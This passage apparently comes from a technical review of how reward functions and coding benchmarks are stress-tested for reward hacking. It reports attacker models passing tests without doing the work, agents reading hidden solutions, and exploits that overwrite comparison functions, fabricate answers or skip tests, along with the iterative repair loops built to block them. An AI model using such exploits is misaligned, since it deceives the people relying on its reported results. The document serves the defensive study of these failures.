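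The graders still had some flaws, which Rajan found by fuzzing, without a language model. Rajan took the reference solutions' outputs for 40 science tasks and corrupted them in 780 ways, for instance by adding noise, shuffling rows or multiplying every value by a constant. Five graders accepted a clearly wrong result. One of them checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it accepted a table whose locations were all missing. The hour-long attacker had finished four of those five tasks without scoring on any. It was looking for ways to avoid the work and did not have the correct answers, so it was unlikely to submit corrupted copies of them.

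### Why the rates differ

| Study | Attacker | What the attacker saw | How the researchers confirmed a flaw | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rajan, SWE-bench Verified | Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 5.5 | Issue, target tests, part of the gold patch | Ran each patch against the gold patch | 22.4% or 57.8% of 49 tasks |
| Rajan, newer benchmarks | Sonnet 5.5 | Task only, then task and tests | Added a check that the reference passes and the hack fails | 1.5% to 23% of tasks |
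| Rajan, science tasks | Agent using Sonnet 5.5 | Task only, for up to an hour | No attack passed | 0 of 61 tasks |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Code | The benchmark's full source code | Scored an exploit that does no work | Near-perfect scores on 9 of 10 benchmarks |
| Zeng and colleagues | Three models | Task only | Language-model judge, with 49 environments checked by hand | 22% of 1,860 tasks |

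These rates can't be used to rank the benchmarks by safety, because they also depend on which model attacked and how. In a rare direct comparison, Zeng and colleagues had three models attack the same 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, with three attempts at each, before making any repairs.

| Attacker | Tasks hacked blind | Tasks hacked with the verifier's code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 95% |
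| GPT-5.6-Sol | 69% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87% | 100% |

Changing the attacker more than doubled the success rate of attacks made without seeing the verifier's code, and providing the code raised the rate to nearly 100 percent for all three attackers. The researchers kept only tasks that a weaker model could solve honestly, so the 102 tasks are not a random sample, and GPT-5.6-Sol judged all the attacks, including its own. Neither limitation is likely to explain differences this large. A report that 20 percent of tasks are hackable therefore means little unless it states which attacker was used, what it could access and how many attempts it had.

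The studies also measure different flaws. BenchJack's near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified comes from a flaw in the shared software, while Rajan's 22.4 percent comes from weak tests in individual tasks, so the two results do not conflict. Running the tests in a separate container could fix the software flaw without fixing the weak tests.

Studies also differ in how they decide that an output is wrong, which matters most when researchers audit ordinary attempts by models not told to cheat. *TestJack* (2026) examined 4,487 passing attempts on five coding benchmarks. It used new tests based on each task's stated requirements and kept only those that the reference solution passed. By this standard, 34.4 percent of the passing attempts violated a requirement.

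On DeepSWE, *TestJack* rejected 43.5 percent of the passing attempts, while Rajan judged only 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9 percent) to be wrong. Rajan first found that 542 of the 1,344 (40 percent) behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement. Two models then screened those differences, and a stricter review by a model confirmed 12 as errors. The audits covered different attempts, so the similarity between 40 and 43.5 percent may be partly chance, but most of the gap in their final results probably comes from the audits' different methods of deciding which differences were errors.

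### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that reject correct solutions, according to both Rajan and OpenAI's page. Wang and colleagues instead write that over half of the sampled tasks had flawed tests that incorrect solutions could pass.

OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks. In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details that a correct solution need not have. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. Another 5.1 percent had other faults.

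In one task, the tests import a function by a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. Another task comes from a change that fixed three separate issues, and its tests cover all three even though its description covers only one. OpenAI had already warned in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* that the original benchmark's tests were often too specific and could reject correct solutions.

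The choice of sample also explains why the audit reveals little about false accepts. A task with lenient tests is easy to pass, so o3 would probably have passed it consistently, and it would not have entered the sample. The 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark either, because the sample was not random. It represents 82 of the 138 audited tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500, and the other 362 were not examined. Rajan's attacks show that SWE-bench Verified also has false accepts. A single test suite can produce both errors if, for instance, it requires a function name that the task never mentions and then checks that function on only one input.

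OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro, the intended replacement, did find both. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and engineers working separately judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was faulty and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests that check too little, which let incomplete fixes pass. The agents put 4.1 percent of the benchmark's tasks in this category, and it was the label engineers chose most often for 9.4 percent. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index because some models had copied solutions from projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

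Both of OpenAI's figures for weak tests are well below the 23 percent that Rajan found in the repaired version of the same benchmark. The samples and definitions differ, but the difference in methods probably also contributes to the gap. OpenAI's reviewers read the tests and looked at attempts by models that were trying to solve the tasks. Rajan's attacker wrote patches specifically to get past the tests, so it could expose weaknesses that attempts to solve the tasks had not revealed.

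## How much a search has covered

When a search finds nothing, its value depends on how thorough it was. People usually describe thoroughness with a coverage figure, but "coverage" has at least four meanings.

| What someone counts | Example | What the search can still miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs tried | A fuzzer runs a checker on a million answers | A flaw that affects one answer in ten million |
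| Reward code executed | The test answers run every line of the checker | A line that is right for most values and wrong for a few |
| Kinds of behaviour reached | An attacker tries guessing, copying and tampering | A kind of attack that nobody listed |
| Existing flaws found | A search finds 8 of a reward's 10 flaws | The other two |

Designers care most about what share of a reward's flaws the search has found. Nobody knows how many flaws a reward has, so designers report one of the other figures instead.

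Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues point out in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code it cannot reach, so a search must run the reward's code. But running the code is not enough. The tolerance rule of the cascade checker in Xin's audit gives the right verdict on both 42.0 and 43 when the reference is 42, yet it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. Code coverage also can't reveal what the designer left out. If a driving reward ignores passenger comfort, a tester can run every line and never notice, because no line deals with comfort.

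Two searches with the same coverage total may also have covered quite different things. The *SBFT Tool Competition 2025 Fuzzing Track* (2025) notes that two fuzzers can in theory cover the same number of edges (jumps from one piece of code to another) with almost none in common. Lists of behaviours have gaps too. BenchJack's eight classes of flaw came from earlier reports of models gaming benchmarks, so an auditor could check all eight without looking for any other kind of flaw.

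### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently at random and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives

> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. After 300 clean tests, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 percent. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives it for samples larger than 30.

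The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the sample. If a docking team tested 300,000 random molecules and found no artifacts, up to one molecule in 100,000 could still be an artifact, which is more than enough to fill the top 100 places in a library of a billion. The team would need about 300 million clean tests to show that such a library contained at most 10 artifacts. Training causes a similar problem because a model's outputs change as it learns, so a clean sample of its early outputs doesn't limit the failure rate of its later ones.

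The bound also covers only the kind of failure that the test could have produced. If the 61 science tasks on which Rajan's hour-long attacker failed were a random sample of similar tasks, that attacker would succeed on at most about 5 percent of them. Fuzzing showed that 12.5 percent of graders were too lenient. The two figures are compatible because the 5 percent limits how often one attacker can succeed in an hour, not how many graders have flaws.

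A confirmed exploit proves that a flaw exists but doesn't show how often people would run into it, because the attacker chose an input that looked likely to fail. On DeepSWE, for instance, Rajan's attacker hacked 8 percent of the tasks, but the audit confirmed only 0.9 percent of ordinary passing patches as wrong.

A tester can estimate the failure rate from a search if they know how much more often the search picks each input than random sampling would, and weight each failure to correct for the difference, as Uesato and colleagues did. A tester who tells a language model to cheat has no such weights, so they can't estimate the rate this way.

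### Estimating what remains from rare discoveries

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same reasoning could apply to flaws. If two searches each find 20 flaws and 10 of the flaws turn up in both, the second search found half of what the first had found. It therefore probably found about half of all the flaws, which would put the total at about 40.

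*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) raises two objections to using this method on software. First, it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability. Second, the calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, but a flaw that is easy for one to find is usually easy for the other. The overlap is then larger than chance would produce, so the estimated total is too low.

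*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts a related method that ecologists use to count species. It treats each test input as an animal caught in a forest. The animal's species is whatever the tester wants to count, such as the path the input takes through the program's code. Böhme's central hypothesis is that the species seen only once or twice carry almost all the available information about those not yet seen.

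The Good–Turing estimator uses the number of species seen exactly once, f₁. The chance that the next input belongs to a new species is about

> f₁ / n

This is because if any given input in the sample had come last, it would have revealed a new species only if no other input belonged to that species. This is true of f₁ of the n inputs.

A second estimator, Chao1, also uses the number of species seen exactly twice, f₂, and the number found so far, S. It puts the total number of species at about

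> S + ((n − 1)/n) · f₁² / (2f₂)

Böhme tried both on libjpeg-turbo, a program that reads image files, using the popular fuzzer AFL. The first two totals in the table follow from the formula.

| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 6,371 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,090 | 95 | 42 | about 5,200 |
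| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | not given | not given | 5,408 |

After a day, the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 8 in 10 million, and the fuzzer had found an estimated 98 percent of the paths it could reach. The true figure was at most about 94 percent, because by the end of the week the fuzzer had found more paths than the one-day estimate of the total.

AFL found no crashes during the week. The chance that the next input will reveal a new vulnerability cannot exceed the chance that it will reveal a new species, provided that a tool recognises each vulnerability as one. Böhme therefore treats the Good–Turing figure as an upper bound on the remaining risk. If the inputs were independent, the 3/n rule would give a smaller upper bound on the chance of a crash, about 2 in 100 million after a day. But that bound would be the same whether the fuzzer had stopped finding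 new paths or was still finding them constantly, and a tester needs to know which is true when deciding whether to stop.

These statistics describe only the inputs the fuzzer can generate from its seeds and mutations. They are also harder to apply to a reward than to crashes, because a wrong score looks like any other score. The cascade gives 10,001 and a correct answer the same verdict by the same path, so a tester without ground truth would count them as one species.

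### When the estimates go wrong

Species estimates can be far too high or far too low. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows that the Good–Turing estimate is often too high when the species are pieces of code, because one input runs many pieces at once. In the paper's example, the first input runs 23 pieces, each seen once, so the estimate, f₁/n, is 23, which can't be a probability. The 100th input enters a rarely used part of the program and runs about 1,000 new pieces, so the estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21.

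Lee and Böhme instead measure the share of inputs that ran some code that no other input ran. In the example, their estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. On real programs, its median error was a fifth of the Good–Turing estimate's. A tester using this estimate to stop at a chosen level of risk would have wasted about a seventh as much time.

Guided fuzzing causes the opposite error. A guided fuzzer builds on its earlier discoveries, so its chance of reaching any particular error rises over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for random testing greatly understate the risk in this case. An engineer who relied on them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. The same problem probably applies to a language-model attacker that learns from its failed attempts.

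Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* that estimates of the total reachable code also tend to be too low. They set out experiments to test a proposed remedy, which is to wait until the species seen once no longer outnumber those seen twice. In the image program, 95 paths had appeared once and 42 twice after a day, so by this rule it was too early to trust the estimate.

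### Why each new discovery costs more

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used runs of two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs to study how the number of discoveries grows with computing power. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time. But finding each additional bug in the same time required multiplying the number of machines, perhaps by two. The researchers simulated extra machines by speeding up the recorded runs and assumed that machines could share discoveries instantly, so a real search would need more machines than they estimated.

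Suppose a reward has five flaws, and a random input triggers them with probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Each flaw takes about ten times as many inputs to find as the one before. If a tester finds the first three in a day, the fourth will take about ten days and the fifth about a hundred.

Böhme and Falk imagine that Google fuzzes with 25,000 machines until it stops finding bugs, then switches to 2.5 million machines and finds five critical bugs in a month. Once Google had fixed those, an attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines would find at most about five more.

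This pattern applies when the same search continues. A different method can easily find a rare flaw, as the solver did in the bin-packing example. When a search finds few new flaws, a designer will therefore usually gain more from a new method than from a larger budget for the old one.

### A worked estimate from three attacks

Rajan's audit contains enough detail to apply these methods to a language-model attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked the same 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in three independent runs. The audit flagged 28, 29 and 28 tasks as hackable, 35 of them in at least one run and 29 in at least two. The three runs made 85 detections in all, so 6 tasks must have appeared once, 8 twice and 21 three times:

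> 6 + (2 × 8) + (3 × 21) = 85

Here each hackable task is a species. Chao2, a version of the Chao estimator for repeated surveys, uses the number of runs m and the number of tasks flagged in exactly one run (Q₁) and exactly two (Q₂):

> S + ((m − 1)/m) · Q₁² / (2Q₂) = 35 + (2/3) · 36/16 = 36.5

This suggests the attacker had missed only one or two of the tasks it could hack. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next detection would be in a task with no earlier detections is 6/85, or about 7 percent.

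The two estimates are slightly inconsistent. At the Good–Turing rate of 7 percent, about two of the roughly 28 detections in a fourth run would be new tasks, but the Chao2 estimate is that only 1.5 tasks remain to be found. The Good–Turing estimate tends to be too high with so few runs. For a task that the attacker hacks half the time, it implies on average a 12.5 percent chance that the fourth run will be the first to flag it, while the true chance is (1/2)⁴, or about 6 percent. The Chao2 estimate may be somewhat low, as such totals often are. Both estimates suggest that more runs would add a few tasks at most.

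However, these numbers describe what Sonnet 5.5 can find with one prompt. Sonnet 4 found 11 hackable tasks in a single run with the same prompt. When Rajan hid the official fix from Sonnet 5.5, it found 14, 18 and 15 in three runs. The tests were the same every time, so the differences came from the attacker and what it could see. A task that an attacker can never hack has a count of zero in every run, as does a task with perfect tests, so no estimate based on that attacker's counts can distinguish the two.

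Counting tasks avoids the problem of deciding whether two exploits use the same bug, but it also hides how many flaws each task has.

### Measuring a search on planted flaws

A designer can test the search by planting flaws and counting how many it finds. If it finds 16 of 20 planted flaws, its recall, the share of known flaws it detects, is 80 percent. If it also finds 12 natural flaws, the reward probably has about 12/0.8 = 15 of them, with three still hidden. This estimate assumes that natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. If recall for natural flaws were only 40 percent, there would be about 30 of them, with 18 still hidden.

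Even a perfect score on a small set of planted flaws is fairly weak evidence of high recall. A search with a true recall of 86 percent would find all the flaws in a set of 20 about one time in 20. To show with 95 percent confidence that recall is at least 95 percent, a designer would have to plant 59 flaws and find every one.

Programmers often plant flaws automatically by making small changes, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". *Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that the changes a test fails to detect, called surviving mutants, give the best available measure of the bugs that remain. If a program contains a small mistake, one possible change would correct it. Any reliable test that could tell the corrected program from the original would already have exposed the mistake, so if the mistake has escaped testing, the correction must be among the surviving mutants. By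 this argument, more survivors mean more remaining bugs, though the number of survivors is not the number of bugs.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave each of 21 text games a simulated file system with a deliberate flaw, and a program recorded whether the agent exploited it. Twelve language models played the games in sessions of three.

| Planted flaw | What counts as exploiting it | Average share of sessions | Range across models |
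| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden solution | Reading a file that contains the answer | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| Logical bug | Using a mistake in the game's code | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| Opponent's instructions exposed | Reading them | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| Opponent's instructions editable | Changing what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

The models were trying to win, not to find every flaw, so these rates don't measure the recall of an adversarial search. A model may never have opened the file system, or it may have noticed a flaw and left it alone. The rates still show that a clean result for one kind of flaw can be misleading. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution, but it used a logical bug in 28 percent of the sessions that had one. Short sessions can also mislead. In a separate experiment, models played ten games of Wordle in a row and often played several games before their first exploit.

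*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) later applied the method to 89 terminal tasks, adding a folder with each task's solution and tests and a note that agents should not explore it. With no other warning, GPT-5.6-Sol opened the planted files in 34.5 percent of tasks and GLM-5.2 in 44.9 percent. The researchers call their method "sound but not complete" because every recorded access happened, but an agent that cheated another way would count as honest.

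They also ran four of their models on two other tests of cheating. On ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by violating the task's specification, the four cheated on 78 to 100 percent of tasks. On EvilGenie, they cheated on at most 2 percent. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the terminal tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench, so a search that relied on it might look thorough or poor depending on which flaws the designer had planted.

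### Rediscovering real loopholes

A designer can use real flaws that someone has already fixed instead of planting new ones. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) did this with regulations in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. Regulations resemble engineered rewards because they set measurable conditions to serve a broader purpose. The researchers took 32 real sets of rules with documented loopholes, removed the amendments that had closed the loopholes, and checked whether a language model would find them again.

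The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, received the original rules and the scoring method, and wrote plans to get a high score without instructions to look for loopholes. A second model simulated the result of each plan, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring plans more likely. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it, so the model had to find another. A language-model judge then compared the plans with the withheld amendments.

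The model rediscovered loopholes matching 61 percent of the amendments. Liu and colleagues compared this result with three methods that searched without training the model. They also built 20 artificial sets of rules with planted loopholes, and a version of each set in an invented world. The table shows recall in percent.

| Search method | Real loopholes | Planted, realistic setting | Planted, invented world |
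| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| Many independent samples | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Repeated prompting with new rules | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real loopholes, but independent sampling and evolutionary search both beat it in the invented worlds. A designer who chose a method based on the invented-world results would have picked independent sampling and found fewer of the real loopholes. Liu and colleagues suggest that the weaknesses in artificial rules are concentrated around the planted loopholes, while real rules have several weaknesses that interact.

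The study also shows that a low rate of new matches does not mean a search is nearly complete. On average, the first strategy that reinforcement learning discovered matched 44 percent of the amendments. The first five together matched 57 percent, the first ten 61 percent, and all the rest added only 0.3 percentage points. The search still missed almost two fifths of the known loopholes.

The 61 percent figure may be too high. The loopholes were public, so the model's training data may have included them. Independent sampling reached 54 percent without further learning, which suggests that the model already had much of the relevant knowledge. Broad plans also earned a lot of credit, and one plan for buying cheap airline tickets matched nine of the ten amendments in its set. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 comparisons, but Liu and colleagues accept that it may sometimes give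 broad strategies too much credit.

The list of amendments is also incomplete, because it includes only loopholes that regulators noticed. Of the distinct strategies that reinforcement learning produced for the real rules, 12.8 percent matched no amendment. Some of these may be real loopholes, and others may be unworkable. For drug patents, the search led to rules that resembled bills Congress had not passed. Recall could well be lower than 61 percent for loopholes that nobody has noticed, since these are probably harder to find.

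### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

*Mutation Analysis* cites evidence that small automatic changes resemble real bugs in both form and effect. This is plausible for slips in a reward's code, such as an overly wide tolerance, but much less plausible for a mistaken idea of what to reward. In CoastRunners, no small change to the code that counted targets would have made the score measure who was winning the race.

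People who plant flaws also tend to choose ones that a search can find. Liu and colleagues had human annotators check that each planted loophole was discoverable but not obvious. This selection should make planted flaws easier to find than natural ones, yet reinforcement learning had lower recall on the planted flaws, perhaps because the model had already read about the natural ones. Recall on planted flaws can therefore be higher or lower than recall on natural ones, so a designer cannot correct for the difference simply by lowering the recall figure.

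A more informative test would use both kinds of flaw and report recall separately for each. For coding tasks, maintainers' repairs are a source of natural flaws. Maintainers have fixed weak tests in benchmarks such as SWE-bench Pro, so a designer could run an attacker on the old version and count how many of those tests it exposes. The repairs should be more recent than the attacker's training data, so that it cannot have memorized the weaknesses.

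## Repairing the reward and searching again

Once a search has confirmed a flaw, the designer can repair the reward. The cascade checker that accepted 10,001 for 10,000 needs a rule that whole numbers must match exactly. But if the new rule compares answers as text, the checker will reject 10000 because the reference has a comma. So the designer has to run the patched checker on answers known to be right, then search again in case the patch left or created another way for wrong answers to pass.

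### Does each patch lead to the next flaw?

A long-standing objection in AI safety is that this cycle may never end. Arbital's article *Nearest unblocked strategy* sets out the argument. Suppose behaviour X gets the highest score, and the designer adds a penalty to rule it out. The optimiser then moves to the highest-scoring behaviour that escapes the penalty, which is often similar to X, because whatever made X score well tends to make similar behaviours score well too. In the article's example, programmers tell an AI to make people happy and then penalise it for planning to give them heroin. It switches to cocaine, then to drugs nobody has listed, and then to paying people to administer the heroin.

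The argument applies only when the search space is too complicated to check completely and the reward does not capture the designer's values exactly. A designer who forbids the centre square in noughts and crosses can easily check the other eight and confirm that none is equivalent. Nobody can do the same for every drug or every Python program. Arbital therefore recommends that designers list what a system may do instead of what it may not do. A commenter under the article goes further and calls ad hoc penalties on an explicit objective "totally doomed".

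The forum post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* proposes that an AI learn from the patches its designer adds. In its example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its designer forbids breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue vase and later a red one, and the designer adds a patch each time. The proposal is for the robot to treat these patches as examples and infer the general rule behind them, which is presumably not to break vases.

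One commenter replied that a sensible person would write a broader patch from the start. Another suggested that learning systems tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about white vases. A third pointed out that this helps only when the intended rule is the simpler one. If people give rewards by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits the evidence may be that button presses are what count.

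Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame and found that damaged warships could swap places with ships held in reserve. The rules allowed this, but players had done it only in desperation. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and by Lenat's account the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole let a fleet stay agile by having a damaged ship sink itself.

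A designer can also train a new reward on the flaws instead of writing a patch for each. Suppose R' scores some bad configurations as 1 when they deserve 0, and an attacker can find them about as often as the system in training does. The designer trains the new reward on the system's outputs, labelled with their R' scores, and on the attacker's finds, labelled −1. A bad configuration that appears equally often in both sets has an average label of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, the correct score. If the system produces it three times as often as the attacker does, the average is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and the new reward is still too high.

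This method therefore needs an attacker that keeps up with the system and whose exploits are actually wrong. Some of the "exploits" that Rajan's attacker found were the official fix, so labelling them −1 would have penalised correct work. The method also produces a learned reward, which a designer can no longer read line by line.

### When a stricter check makes cheating pay

Most patches make a verifier stricter, so they can replace false accepts with false rejects. Suppose a verifier accepts any program whose result is close enough to a reference value. Of 100 correct programs, most return results that differ slightly from the reference because of rounding. Of 100 cheating programs, 92 guess a plausible value and 8 return a copied answer. Suppose also that the model writes a correct program in 60 percent of its honest attempts and its other honest attempts never pass.

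| Allowed difference | Correct programs accepted | Cheating programs accepted | Average reward, honest attempts | Average reward, cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 100 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 95 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 8 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Tightening the limit from 0.1 to 0.01 is clearly worthwhile. Tightening it again gives the fewest false accepts, but it makes cheating earn more reward than honest work, because most correct programs fail while copied answers match the reference exactly and pass at any limit.

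In general, honest attempts earn more on average when

> s(1 − b) > a

where s is the chance that an honest attempt is correct, b is the false-reject rate and a is the chance that a cheating attempt passes. A repair that lowers a can still make matters worse if it raises b too much, so a designer has to measure both.

### Tests that fail on the correct solution

Rajan found that language models often make this mistake when they repair test suites. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote new tests for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each meant to block a particular exploit. A useful test must pass on the gold patch and fail on the exploit. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the gold patch, 65 (61.9 percent) failed. Six failing tests from another run were examined more closely, and each had a definite bug, such as a wrong import path or a check that expected the opposite of a function's documented behaviour.

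Having a second model review the tests did not solve the problem. Over four runs, a model judge decided 92 times that a test blocked its exploit. Rajan could check 61 of these verdicts by running the code, and 30 were wrong. In 14 cases the test failed on the gold patch, and in 16 it passed on both the gold patch and the exploit, so it blocked nothing. Discarding, before the judge saw them, any tests that failed on the gold patch removed the first kind of error, but the judge was still wrong on 16 of 42 checkable verdicts.

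In the run without that filter, the judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were repaired, while execution confirmed only one. The filtered run repaired two, but a file mix-up had given it mostly the wrong exploits to block, so we can learn little about the filter's value by comparing the runs.

Eight tasks and an older model are a narrow basis for estimating a general failure rate. Rajan later got much better results by running every repair to check it. The new process produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches that the original tests had accepted in an open coding agent's training data. It also produced a verified fix for each of the 35 tasks that Rajan had hacked in four newer benchmarks.

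Such a test is guaranteed to block the wrong patch it was run on, but it may also block other wrong patches or reject correct ones. On eight tasks from DeepSWE, Rajan ran the new tests on 437 patches that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 31, including the 12 known wrong patches. Nobody has reviewed the other 19, so they could be wrong patches that the original tests missed or correct patches that the new tests shouldn't have rejected.

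### Attacking the repaired version

Rerunning the original exploit is a poor test of a repair. Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent the exploits that BenchJack had built for ten benchmarks and told it to patch the flaws. Almost every original exploit then stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked the patched benchmarks from scratch, only four of the patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly vulnerable.

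Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to benchmark design. If the agent and the evaluator run in the same process, for instance, the agent can usually get around any check the patch adds. Developers have to separate the two, which may mean redesigning the benchmark.

The researchers continued with the four benchmarks that had responded well: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds of patching and attacking, fewer than 10 percent of tasks were hackable on each benchmark, and none were hackable on WebArena or OSWorld. Selecting benchmarks that had already responded well made this result more likely, and a different attacker might still find exploits. A low hack rate also doesn't show whether correct work still passes.

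### Isolating the verifier before repairing it

Zeng and colleagues (October 2026) dealt with the design problem first. Their system runs each task's reference solution and builds a list of expected outputs from the files that solution changes. For every attempt, it then copies only the files on the list into a fresh container and grades the attempt there. This resembles the list of permitted strategies that Arbital recommends, but applied to files.

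A loop then repairs what remains:

1. In the attack step, a model reads the current verifier's code and has up to three attempts to pass without doing the task.
2. In the repair step, a model studies the successful exploit and changes the verifier, the agent's working environment or the list of files.
3. In the validation step, a reviewing model rejects any repair that removes or weakens a real check. The system then grades a stored collection of correct solutions again, and all of them must pass. Finally, a model that has not seen the verifier must solve the task from its instructions.

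If a repair fails validation, the repairing model gets the reasons and tries again. If it passes, the next attack targets the new version. The system allows up to 15 rounds. It stops early after three failed attacks in a row, but only if it has made at least one repair and no earlier attack has earned full reward on the current version.

GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, attacked and repaired 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The researchers then tested the results with Claude Opus 5, a stronger model. The table gives the percentage of Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

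| Stage | Honest attempts | Attacks without the verifier's code | Attacks with the verifier's code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original tasks | 93.1 | 69.9 | 99.3 |
| After isolation | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8 | 18.3 | 76.8 |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8 | 13.1 | 72.9 |
| After 10 rounds | 91.5 | 12.7 | 67.0 |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |

Isolation alone accounts for about two thirds of the drop in attacks made without reading the code. It made little difference against attackers that could read the code, probably because they can target weak checks instead of tampering with the grading. Most of the improvement against these attackers came from the repairs.

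The two kinds of attack also suggest different points at which to stop repairing. After five rounds, further repairs hardly affected attacks made without the code, but the success rate of attacks made with it kept falling by about a percentage point per round. After the last round, Opus 5 could still hack 71.6 percent of the tasks at least once in three attempts if it had the code, so most of the repaired verifiers still contained a flaw that an existing model could find.

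The success rate of honest attempts fell only slightly, from 93.1 to 91.2 percent, which suggests that the repairs rejected little correct work. The researchers counted every honest attempt that passed as a success without checking the solution, so some of the fall may come from wrong solutions that the stricter verifiers caught.

### One repair or many

To test whether the repetition mattered, Zeng and colleagues also repaired each verifier only once. They collected up to 15 successful attacks on the isolated version of each task and gave them to the repairing model together. The next table compares the results, again as percentages of Opus 5's attempts.

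| Method | Honest attempts | Attacks without the code | Attacks with the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation only | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
| One repair, validated | 93.8 | 24.5 | 83.3 |
| One repair, not validated | 83.0 | 18.6 | 72.5 |
| Repeated repair, validated | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |
| Repeated repair, not validated | 71.2 | 7.5 | 57.5 |

Repeated repair with validation blocked more attacks than either kind of single repair. It also cost about $1.45 per task in recorded model calls, compared with $0.24 for the single repairs. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation may explain part of the advantage.

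There is also good reason to expect repeated searches to help. Attacks collected in advance all target the old verifier, so they cannot reveal weaknesses that the repair introduces, and they may miss routes that an attacker would try only after the easy ones have closed. In one task, an attacker disabled a comparison function that the tests relied on. The repair supplied a new function, but the next attack overwrote that too, so the next repair moved the comparisons into the tests. Later attacks fabricated answers or skipped tests, which led to further repairs. Opus 5 failed in all three attempts on the final version, even with the code, but succeeded in all three on the version with a single repair, which still relied on the original comparison function.

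Validation made the verifiers easier to attack, because the system had to discard some strict repairs, but it was still worth having. Before any repairs, Opus 5 passed more often by attacking with access to the code than by working honestly (99.3 against 93.1 percent). After repeated repair with validation, the pass rate for honest work was 28 percentage points higher than for attacks. Without validation, the lead was 14 points, because many honest attempts failed.

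Each validation step can catch errors that the others miss. In an image classifier task, one repair passed on all 11 stored solutions, but the fresh attempt failed because its program needed a file that the repair had removed from the list. The repairing model restored the file and kept its new checks. Zhong and colleagues, whose earlier system Zeng and colleagues built on, checked repairs only against the reference solution, without a fresh attempt, on KernelBench, a set of tasks for writing fast graphics-processor code. One repair blocked a legitimate way of compiling the code, and the check missed the error because the reference solution did not use that method.

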